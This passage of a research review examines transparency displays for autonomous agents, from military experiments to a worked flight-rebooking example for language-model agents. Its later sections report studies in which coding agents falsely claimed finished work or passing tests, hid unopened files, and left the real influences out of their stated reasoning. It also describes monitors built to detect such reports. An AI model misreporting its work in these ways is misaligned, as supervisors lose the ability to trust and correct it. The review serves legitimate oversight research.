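| Patton and colleagues, ships | A sentence giving the reason | Not measured | A short pause when it first appeared |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, components | Activity shown beside components, with messages | Lower | Faster responses |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant-wide agent | Two separate displays | No change | Fewer problems noticed |

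Transparency tended to slow people down when designers added text or separate screens, and to speed them up when designers put graphics next to information people were already using. Gegoff and colleagues give the same explanation for why their participants became faster when people in some earlier studies had not. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways.

The reductions in workload are also small. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the display changed the average workload rating by less than five points, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 15.

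A lower workload rating is an improvement only if people did the same checking with less effort, and some evidence suggests that they checked less. When the Recommender labelled its advice "highly confident", people rated their workload lower and decided faster, but they also accepted more wrong plans. The fullest display likewise made people faster, less burdened and more inclined to agree, but no better at rejecting wrong plans. We would expect this pattern if the charts worked partly by reassuring people. But d′ also rose, so reassurance cannot be the whole explanation.

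Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier experiments, a transparent display did not appear to protect people from the effects of a second task or time pressure. Both reduced accuracy even when people had the fuller display. If the display freed some of a person's mental capacity, it should have offered some protection.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a compact graphical display does not usually make short decisions feel harder and often makes them quicker. The studies give much less support for extending this to long text, separate screens or hours of monitoring. The plant-wide nuclear experiment also shows that people can miss more of what is going on without reporting extra workload.

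### Does trust become better calibrated?

Gegoff and colleagues varied the agent's reliability, so their results show whether trust followed it. Trust averaged 3.1 out of 5 when the Recommender was 90% reliable and 2.3 when it was 65% reliable. The display affected neither the level of trust nor the gap between the two versions. People received feedback after every mission, so they had learned from the Recommender's record how good it was.

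Other studies, including the 2024 vehicle experiment and the ship experiment, did find that transparency raised trust, although the agent was no more reliable. In the ship experiment, people's decisions did not improve. Usability ratings are also inconsistent, and Bhaskara notes that they were higher with uncertainty information in one of the two Army planner experiments and lower in the other.

Chen and colleagues predicted in 2014 that transparency would improve trust calibration, and the evidence for this is stronger in people's behavior than in their self-reports. With the fullest display, people who rated an unreliable Recommender poorly still accepted nearly all its correct plans, as someone with well-calibrated trust would. But calibrated trust also means rejecting bad advice. Several early proposal studies found that transparency helped people do this, as did Wright and colleagues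 with one of RoboLeader's messages, but the pooled Australian results and the ship experiment showed no improvement.

One difference may be how much work the explanations took to use. RoboLeader's reason was easy to check, but using the Recommender's charts meant comparing several symbols and numbers with a map.

### How far the results reach

Twelve of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used students or other people without relevant expertise, and four used experts. The later vehicle experiments also relied mainly on students, who had watched about 40 minutes of training and completed 20 practice missions. Experts might notice errors that novices miss, but they might also ignore a display that duplicates what they know.

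Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that an experiment in which every participant uses both displays needs 73 people to have a 95% chance of detecting the typical effect on accuracy in their earlier work. The smallest study in the 2022 review had far fewer. Only five of the review's 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, so few can show whether a gain in one came with a loss in another.

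Participants in the vehicle experiments also had easier conditions than people have in most workplaces. They made only one decision at a time, chose between two options, and found out straight after each mission whether the Recommender had been right. A supervisor who approves an agent's plan may not learn for weeks, or ever, that it was a bad one. She would have much less chance to discover how reliable the agent is, and an explanation that only sounds convincing could mislead her for longer.

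The later experiments also added information cumulatively, so a designer who can fit only some of the SAT model's information on a screen still has little evidence about which part to leave out.

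## How do the three levels map onto a language-model agent?

A language-model agent can supply information for every SAT level, but from two sources that deserve different amounts of trust. The program that runs the model's tool calls can keep an exact record of them. The rest is text in which the model describes its own goals, reasons and expectations.

The table lists what an interface could show, sorted by level and source. A preview shows the product of an action, such as a draft email, before the agent carries it out. A dry run reports what an action would change without making the change.

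| SAT level | What the interface can show | What the program can record | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, plan, current tool call, permissions | The user's original request, the tool call and its inputs, the permitted tools | The goal as the model interprets it, the plan |
| 2 | Reasons, sources, the user's constraints | Pages and files the agent opened, limits the user typed into a form | Stated reasoning, constraints the model took from the request, assumptions that fill its gaps |
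| 3 | Expected effects, uncertainty, whether the user can undo the action | Previews, dry-run results, price quotes, a designer's warning on irreversible tools | Predictions, stated confidence |

The two kinds of information can look identical on a screen. "Opened the fare page at 09:12" might be a line from the program's log, in which case the visit happened. It might also be a sentence the model wrote, in which case the user depends on the model to report truthfully, and it may not. A designer can reduce this dependence by moving items from the last column to the one before it, for example by asking the user to type a price limit into a box instead of leaving the model to find it in a sentence.

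*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that reports no user studies of its own, lists seven things an agent could reveal: its goal, its beliefs about the world, its plans, its memory, its exchanges with tools, the policies that constrain it, and outcomes. Most of these fit SAT Levels 1 and 2. Outcomes don't necessarily meet Level 3, because the survey uses the term for actions and their effects, which a user could learn about afterwards. Level 3 requires a forecast that arrives early enough for the user to stop the action.

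### Rebooking a flight

Suppose Maria has a ticket from Lisbon to Berlin that lands at 21:40 on Thursday. She tells an agent to move her to a flight that arrives before 18:00 and to spend no more than €150 extra. The agent can search the airline's site, read her email and pay with a stored card. At SAT Level 1, its interface might show this:

> Goal: replace Thursday's 21:40 arrival in Berlin with one before 18:00, for €150 or less. Plan: compare flights, choose one, pay the difference. Now: reading fares on the airline's site. Permissions: can charge the card ending 4417 without further approval.

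Maria may think she asked for a list of options. The last line shows her that the agent can buy a ticket, and she still has time to withdraw that permission. If she has two bookings on Thursday, she can also check in the first line whether the agent picked the right one.

The Level 2 message comes once the agent has chosen:

> I chose the 10:30 flight via Frankfurt, which arrives at 16:25 and costs €118 extra. I rejected the only direct flight that would arrive in time, which costs €171 extra. I counted only the fare difference towards the €150 limit. I took these details from the airline's site at 09:12.

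Maria has a suitcase. Her old ticket included it, but the new fare doesn't, and the airline charges €45 for a bag, so the real cost is €163, which is over her limit. If the agent had shown only the flight and the €118, the choice would have looked fine. The words "fare difference only" give her a chance to notice that the agent left out the bag fee. If the direct flight's fare includes a bag, it costs only €8 more in total, and she may decide it is worth it. The Army's planner made the same kind of mistake.

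The Level 3 message comes before payment:

> If you approve, the airline will charge €118 and cancel your current ticket. Neither step can be reversed. The connection in Frankfurt is 45 minutes, and if you miss it, the next flight lands at 19:30. The agent has no data on how often passengers miss this connection. The fare may rise before payment, and the agent will stop if it goes above €150.

Without this message, Maria could treat her approval as a reservation she can cancel tomorrow, or tell a client she will be in Berlin by half past four. The last four sentences contain the uncertainty information (U). A display that read "90% confident" would be shorter and look more precise, but with no data behind it, the number could easily reassure her for no reason.

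The promise to stop at €150 is more or less reliable depending on its source. If the model wrote it, it is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, but if the payment tool rejects any charge above €150, it is a fact about the system and the user no longer has to trust the model to keep to the limit.

The three messages total about 130 words, which is reasonable for one irreversible purchase, but few users would read that much for each of the forty small steps before it. RoboLeader's most effective explanation was a single phrase. A sensible design would probably keep Level 1 on screen in a line or two, offer Level 2 when the agent makes a choice, and require Level 3 only before steps the user can't undo.

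### Where published proposals put goals and plans

Researchers who have adapted the three levels to newer agents place goals and plans differently from SAT, which puts both at Level 1. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent's current state at Level 1, its goals, constraints and decision logic at Level 2, and its planned actions and predicted outcomes at Level 3. Li and colleagues built on Endsley's theory of SA, and a plan concerns the future, so grouping it with projection is defensible.

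But the choice changes what Maria would see on a "Level 1" display. Under SAT, it includes the goal, so she can see that the agent is about to change the wrong trip. Under the other scheme, it might only read "searching the airline's site", and she wouldn't see the misunderstanding until Level 2. Plans and outcomes are also worth separating, because an agent can carry out its plan perfectly by buying the 10:30 ticket and Maria can still miss her connection. If an experiment found that "Level 3" helped people, readers would need to check whether the researchers had added a forecast or just the plan.

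Li and colleagues combine the levels with two other choices: how far ahead a message covers, from the next movement to the overall strategy, and which sense it uses. In their scenarios, a delivery drone beeps as it descends, a factory robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when it is ready to drill, and a car projects two routes onto the road with their times and costs. They intend the scheme for agents in general, but none of the three scenarios involves a language-model agent. They mention pilot deployments but give no user data from them.

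Some of their advice would need changing for an agent like Maria's. They recommend delivering Level 1 information in real time and holding Level 3 information until a lull in the user's work. That works if the agent also waits for the lull, but if it pays before then, the forecast arrives too late to be useful.

### Air traffic control and nuclear plants

*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) cites SAT directly but also describes planned actions as part of Level 3. It proposes ten requirements for language-model systems that advise air traffic controllers, including transparency, projection, a record of how the system reached each conclusion, and monitoring of the system's own reliability.

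In its running example, an aircraft turns off course to avoid bad weather. Separate agents process the weather, the pilot's intention and the risk of conflict with another aircraft. The system predicts a conflict four to five minutes ahead and shows the controller its assessment, possible solutions and similar past cases, marked as urgent. At most, the system can prepare a response for the controller to accept with one action. The agents only read operational data and never send commands, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

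Hildebrandt counts the workflow diagram as a form of transparency, since it shows which steps ran, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. A program can record all of this, but a box labelled "conflict detection" doesn't explain why the model inside it reached its conclusion. Hildebrandt considers self-monitoring the hardest requirement, because checking a system's stated confidence requires knowing the correct answer, which is available in a simulation but hard to establish in real operations. For the same reason, uncertainty is the hardest part of SAT to report accurately.

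According to the paper, a plain language model fails most of the ten requirements, while a multi-agent system with a structured database could, in principle, meet all of them. These ratings are the proposer's judgement, not test results, and Hildebrandt describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated".

In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes a shared workroom for nuclear plants where operators and several agents exchange messages. One agent tracks alarms, another finds procedures, and another challenges weak claims. The proposal also builds on Endsley, but it does not use SAT and includes no user data.

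Its most useful addition to the mapping is a rule that every tool result an agent uses should carry its source, time, query and scope. An agent that reports a closed valve must therefore also report how and when it got that information. Giving the time alone can do harm, as it did with RoboLeader. Hildebrandt would pair it with a maximum age for readings and a warning when a reading exceeds that age.

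### What builders ask for

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating language-model agents and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had jobs such as product management and design. Many of the answers fit the SAT levels, although the researchers did not organise the interviews by level.

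One builder wanted to see what information an agent had at each decision, because bad information could enter at that point. Another wanted a log of what the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool, and how they interacted. These are requests for SAT Levels 1 and 2. The builders hardly mentioned forecasts. The closest was one builder who had asked models to estimate their confidence in each reply and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen level.

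Several builders wanted a clear statement of what the system can't do, which no SAT level covers. One pointed out that products usually come with a list of what they can do and very rarely with one of what they can't. Such a statement is closer to Lyons' analytical model, which covers how a system works in general.

The builders also distinguished between developers, who need the inner workings to find faults, and other users, who need a summary. One builder thought it was too early to offer users much transparency. The "catch-22" in the title is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but early adopters first want proof that the system works. Another builder observed that people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong.

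These are the opinions of agent builders at one company, so they show what builders find missing, but not whether supplying it would improve anyone's decisions.

### What existing interfaces show

Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026), an article for designers, describes two common extremes. A black box hides everything except the result, while a "data dump" streams every log line to the user, who learns to ignore it and lacks the context to fix problems. The article favours interface elements such as intent previews, which show an action before the agent takes it.

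Researchers have built interfaces that fall between these extremes. WaitGPT, which *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes in its review of related work, visualizes data-analysis code as the model writes it, so that users can follow the analysis and correct it midway. DiLLS, a system for developers, first shows the overall plan and the agents' progress, and lets the developer open individual actions and operations when needed, according to *From Review to Reuse* (2026).

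These designs mostly cover SAT Level 1 and the part of Level 2 that code or intermediate results can reveal. An intent preview reaches Level 3 only if it includes consequences. For example, "pay €118" states only a planned action, but adding "and lose the present ticket" makes it a forecast.

### Actions that no designer listed

The designers of the soldiers' robot knew its possible actions in advance, so they could prepare an icon for each reason it might act and a display of each action's effect on resources. An agent that operates a web browser can do whatever a website allows, so its designers can't know all its possible actions in advance.

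This weakens the most dependable part of the table. A designer can attach a warning to a tool called "delete file", but a tool called "click" might open a menu or pay for a flight. The program's exact record of the click doesn't show which of these happened. To warn Maria, the interface needs information about what the button does on that page, and often the only source is the model's own reading of the page. A dry run would help, but most websites don't offer one.

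### Plans that change during a long run

*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a conceptual paper without data. It argues that shared awareness between a person and an agent may not last, because the agent can change its course of action, make claims that are hard to verify, and behave differently from one occasion to the next.

The first of these affects approvals. Suppose Maria approves the 10:30 flight and it sells out before the agent pays. The agent finds a 06:00 flight that meets both of her limits, since it arrives before 18:00 and costs less than €150 extra, but she never agreed to leave that early. Dynamic SAT already requires the display to update goals, reasons and forecasts together. For an agent that acts by itself, the display should also show how the new plan differs from the one the user approved, and the designer has to decide which differences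 need a new approval.

SAT Level 1 includes the agent's progress. A vehicle's progress can be shown as a position on a map, but the progress of an agent that has made three hundred tool calls has to be summarized, and the summary can omit something important. In the plant proposal, Hildebrandt warns that a summary may drop a disagreement between agents or a correction from a human, and proposes listing decisions, open questions, disagreements and outdated information separately. A returning operator should be able to ask what has changed, what is newly uncertain and what needs a human decision. Hildebrandt also suggests testing whether trained users can leave an active workroom, come back and correctly identify the state of the plant. Few SAT experiments have tested anything like this, because their participants mostly stayed at the screen.

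Changes between runs are even harder to show, and no SAT level covers them. The agent's maker may update the model, or the agent's memory of past conversations may alter what it looks up. After ten good bookings, Maria might reasonably trust the agent with an eleventh, but if the model changed last night, those ten bookings are weaker evidence than she thinks.

### Sub-agents

Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents, each with its own instructions and share of the information. SAT's question of what the agent is doing then has several answers, which may conflict.

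Hildebrandt explains that a language-model agent works from a snapshot of the available text, assembled when the program calls it, and doesn't perceive anything new while it writes. In one of the paper's examples, the agents discussing a procedure assume that a pump is available, while those discussing alarms have established that it isn't. Each discussion is coherent, but the overall picture is wrong. A third agent may then summarise the two as if they agreed.

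In Maria's case, one sub-agent might find the flight that lands at 16:25 while another reads an email that moves her meeting to 16:00. Even if a display showed each sub-agent's goal, reasons and forecast perfectly, Maria would still have to spot the conflict herself, so a useful display would have to show the combined plan and any unresolved disagreement. Asking another agent to check for conflicts helps less than it seems to if all the agents run on the same model, because their errors are then likely to be correlated, as Hildebrandt notes in the air traffic paper.

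Opinions differ on how an interface should show agents working together. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed would show agents that talk back and forth as a group chat, and agents that follow a set process as a diagram. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents converse. For simple question-and-answer work, Hildebrandt recommends a single agent, which is easier to supervise.

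### Users who are not operators

RoboLeader's participants had some training, and their job was to monitor the convoy. People who use a language-model agent usually just want to get something done and have no training in supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says these users must pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether its steps are safe and foreseeing their consequences. It calls the controls current agents provide for this poorly designed.

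Many users don't watch an agent while it works. *From Review to Reuse* cites a study that found developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. A running display of Level 1 information is of little use to these users. They need messages that reach them away from the display before the agent does anything irreversible, and a record to read at the end.

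A military operator also usually starts with a well-defined mission, whereas Maria hasn't worked out exactly what she wants and never thought about whether the €150 includes a suitcase. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites studies of data visualisation in which models made consequential choices that users had left open, without the users noticing. At SAT Level 2, the agent should show the constraints it considered. With a language-model agent, it may be more important to show the assumptions it made where the user gave no constraint, because she can't remember to check a limit she never set.

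### Questions, edits and Dynamic SAT

Dynamic SAT, in which people can correct an agent's goals, reasoning and forecasts, suits language-model agents better than the original model does. In 2018, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggested adding a chat box to the planner simulation so that operators could send the agent information at all three levels. It noted that either operators would need extensive training or the agent would have to reliably understand natural language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. Maria can type "go over the limit if there's a direct flight" without learning any commands.

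The agent can also ask. A question such as "Does the €150 include your suitcase?" is transparency in both directions, since it reveals a gap in the agent's information and collects the missing fact. Questions take up people's time, however, and Mirsky and colleagues point to research on weighing the cost of an interruption against the value of the information. In its simplest form, an agent should ask when

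p × L > c

where p is the probability of guessing wrong, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Maria has a suitcase, a wrong guess would cost her €45, and she would pay €2 to avoid an interruption. The expected loss is €9, so the agent should ask. If there is a 50% chance of choosing the wrong seat and she values the right one at €3, the expected loss is €1.50 and the agent should just pick a seat.

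The rule leaves out delay. If Maria answers four hours later, the fare may have gone up. It also works only for gaps that the agent recognises. An agent that never considers luggage has no p to calculate and will not ask about it. An editable plan can catch some of these cases, because Maria may read "fare difference only" and think of her suitcase without being asked.

A language-model agent may understand a correction without acting on it. The correction may be just one line in a long text, and nothing guarantees that the model will revise its earlier plan or that the next summary will include the correction. Designers can give the correction lasting effect by storing the limit outside the conversation, having the program enforce it, and requiring a new plan and forecast whenever the user changes it. Mirsky and colleagues similarly want users to be able to restrict an agent's choices, including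 its tools and resources, without specifying every action.

People who read an editable plan first may stop looking for a better one. The 2018 paper cites an experiment by Smith, McCoy and Layton on software for planning flights. When the software made a poor recommendation, 36% of the people who saw it before exploring the options themselves followed it. An agent could ask Maria for her limits before proposing anything, or list the rejected flights next to the chosen one so that she can compare them.

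## Can a language model report truthfully at each level?

In the Army's experiments, the researchers wrote the reasons that the agents displayed, and those reasons were accurate. A language-model agent writes its own plans, reasons and reports, which can be wrong and still read well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has not had to consider this, because it assumed that a designer decided what the display would contain.

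The problem of truthful reporting differs by level. A log can largely establish what an agent did, but not why the agent did it or what will happen next.

### Do plans and reports match the actions?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its final report. To make the three comparable, they sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

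The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the agent's actions, it recovered about a fifth of those in the log.

Most of this gap is expected in a summary. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even though a claim like "I fixed the login page" may honestly summarise twenty of them. The figures show that a reader sees little of the process, but they don't show that the reports are false.

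Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so straying wasn't a sign of bad work. But someone who reads the plan at SAT Level 1 and doesn't check the agent's later actions will often be wrong about what it did.

The researchers also asked whether reports describe the plan or what the agent did. Their "repair index" is the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If its report lists all three steps, the plan contains 3/3 of them and the log 2/3, so the index is +1/3.

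The median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports fitted the log better when agents followed their plans and fitted the plan better when agents departed from it most.

Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers built the measures. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report badly, which raises both the measured departure from the plan and the repair index. Adjusting for the lengths of all three records barely changed the result, but the researchers did not adjust for the variety of actions in the log. The drift towards the plan is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

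The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. The researchers reported this disagreement and therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate of how many claims were false.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate, based on human annotation of 435 reports sampled from the same collection of sessions. One annotator compared each report with the record and another checked the result. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

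In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work before making these claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set the tasks themselves, so they could measure false claims of completion more exactly. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to describe how they had scoped the review. A program counted a file as opened if the model had received at least one line found only in that file.

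In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 622 of those 774 (80%), its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for easier work.

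### Does stated reasoning give the real reasons?

Nothing logs an agent's reasons, so researchers have to test SAT Level 2 indirectly. They give a model information that could sway its answer, such as a hint, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasoning mentions the information. *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others in which the models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

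Those hints are artificial, and an agent gets much of its information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, therefore tested whether it matters where the information comes from. They asked 15 models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave them signs of the user's preference, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some signs were plain summaries, while others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference.

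Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how it reached the model. The researchers then measured how often an answer followed it without the reasoning recording any decision to do so:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the preference and the model acknowledges this in its reasoning in 40% of those cases, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. All 15 models had higher silent adoption when the preference came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points, although the wording was identical. This matters because a supervisor most needs the agent to mention influences she did not type herself.

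The rate of silent adoption is less certain than the direction of the gap, because other language models judged the transcripts and a second judge gave different rates. The experiment tested opinions, not actions such as buying a ticket.

When Gema and colleagues instructed models to name their sources, the gap in silent adoption between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for user messages.

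*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes agents that carried out the decisions they stated, though those decisions often did not follow from their own reasoning. A supervisor could trust what such an agent said it would do more than its explanation of why. The paper also warns that the measured rate of mismatch can vary tenfold with the method used to extract the decision from the text, so a single percentage for how "faithful" a model's reasoning is means little.

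### What a false reason does to a supervisor

Suppose Maria's agent finds an old email in which she complains about early starts, and drops a cheaper 07:00 flight because of it. It then tells her that it chose the 10:30 flight because it arrives before 18:00 and costs less than €150 extra. Maria checks both facts, finds them true and approves. She doesn't know that the email mattered, so she can't tell the agent that she no longer minds getting up early.

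She trusts the agent more, but her trust isn't better calibrated, because she checked the facts in the explanation and the explanation didn't include the mistake. After ten approvals like this, she may believe she has tested the agent's judgement ten times, whereas without explanations she would know she hadn't.

A false reason can also make a supervisor reject good advice. If RoboLeader had recommended a detour because of a sniper but given a bomb as the reason, an operator who knew the bomb was gone would have kept to the original route and driven past the sniper.

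*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that showing people a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, can make it harder for them to detect wrong answers. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people calibrate their trust. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), earlier research found that explanations tended to make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

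### Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it finished.

The table compares the estimates with the results. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so a value of 0.5 means the estimates separated successes from failures no better than a coin toss.

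| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | Separation, before the work | Separation, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. If an agent reports 73% confidence on every task and succeeds on 35%, the interface can display 35% instead. That number would be right on average, but a user couldn't use it to decide which tasks to check. The poor separation between successes and failures is therefore the more serious problem for a display at SAT Level 3.

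Seeing the finished work did not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. If anything, they were slightly worse, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident. In most GPT and Claude runs, confidence fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks.

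Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating their chance of success reduced the share of failed tasks with estimates of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. However, GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would have worked as well. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failures, but the sample was too small to be confident of this difference.

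Newer models err in different directions when they rate their own work, so a correction that suits one model may make another's estimates worse. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Yet on one task where GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both recognised that the work had gone badly, each guessed about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

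Training may work better than correction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's confidence at each step on whether the whole attempt succeeded, and reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome.

All these studies concern the chance of success, which is only part of SAT Level 3. An agent could correctly predict that it will rebook Maria's flight but fail to predict that she will lose her baggage allowance.

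### Is imperfect reasoning still worth showing?

Incomplete stated reasoning can still be useful, since a supervisor could learn from whatever the model does mention. In a test of this, Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read the transcripts, sometimes with the reasoning and sometimes without it, and score how far each answer had adapted to the user's preference.

When given the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna separated adapted answers from the rest with a score of 0.71 to 0.73, on the same scale as the table above. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the preference came through a tool. The reasoning raised a weaker model's score by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. In this test, most of the useful information was already in the answer. Reasoning might add more when the outcome shows less about what caused it, as with a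 choice of flight.

The case for showing the model's account is stronger when the model admits failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it.

A report that admits no gap is much less informative than one that does. In the runs by Smyth and colleagues, 32% of agents opened every file. Excluding the 152 runs whose reports admitted a gap raises that share only to 37%. A supervisor can reasonably act on a problem the agent reports, but a report without one should give her little reassurance.

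Users often can't see much of the reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters long. The reasoning of some newer models also appears less useful for monitoring than that of earlier ones.

### Displays that depend less on the model's word

At SAT Level 1, designers can build the display from the log. Smyth and colleagues counted the files that agents opened, and software could show users the same kind of count, such as 31 of 44 files, without relying on a model's judgement. The count would be informative, because agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and only 2% of the time otherwise. The researchers did not test whether users would act on such a count.

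Claims about outcomes are harder to handle. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. They suggest linking each such claim to the action that verified it and marking claims that have none. This would catch the missing test run, but not the "Done" from the agent that pushed to the wrong repository, because that agent did run its tests and did push.

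An independent check can compare the claim with both the request and the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim to check a report against the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

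FaithDetector performs much better than the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, so designers need to validate a checker before they rely on it. Yang and colleagues have not tested how FaithDetector affects readers' decisions. Readers might examine the flagged claims more carefully, but they might also stop checking the unflagged ones, including the 13% of unfaithful claims that FaithDetector misses.

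For SAT Level 2, the most promising approach is to make the model's answer depend on the reason it states. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on an intermediate step they had written down, such as a filled-in checklist. The answers often didn't depend on that step when the models wrote them directly, but this problem nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets when the models instead had to pass the step to a software tool.

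Maria's agent could work the same way. If it writes "limit €150, fare only" and a program uses that line to filter the flights, the constraint on her screen is the one that determined the list. This doesn't show why the agent interpreted her limit that way.

At SAT Level 3, a dry run can replace the model's forecast with a computed one, if the tool supports dry runs. For websites and other tools that don't, a separate system can learn to predict what a click or tool call will do before the agent commits to it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) surveys such systems. Their predictions also need to be tested for accuracy.

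*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for tasks that a web agent repeats. The system runs a task several times and uses the successes and failures to describe what the page should look like before and after key steps. On later runs, the agent checks the page against these descriptions and shows the user any mismatch. Success rates rose from 24% to 70% across fifteen tasks. The method wouldn't help much with a one-off booking, because there are no earlier runs to learn from.

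### Showing users what happens inside the model

Another approach uses the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state as it processes text. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) turned activations into a display that ordinary users could read.

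They worked with a small open model and six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of honesty). For each trait, they prompted the model to behave in opposite ways, such as sycophantically and honestly, and averaged its activations in each case. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, for the trait. When a user sends a message, the system takes the activations at its end, a, and calculates

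s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score s measures how far the model's state lies along that direction. Because the system calculates s before the model replies, the display can warn the user of a change before it appears in the text.

In an experiment with 246 people, participants predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, then talked to it and judged how it had behaved. Some saw no scores, some a fixed chart and some a chart that changed during the conversation. Both charts improved people's predictions and judgements by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced their overconfidence. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one.

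That is direct evidence that signals from a model's internals can improve people's calibration. But the participants used a chatbot, not an agent with tools, and the scores described its manner, not its reasons or its chance of success. The researchers validated the scores with prompts that explicitly told the model how strongly to show each trait. A score is harder to validate when nothing in the text shows the trait, which is when a supervisor would need it most.

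*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Using three small models, it trains a simple classifier to predict from a coding agent's activations whether the task will succeed. A display based on such a classifier could supply the uncertainty information (U) without asking the agent. But designers would need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

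## What have user studies of language-model agents found?

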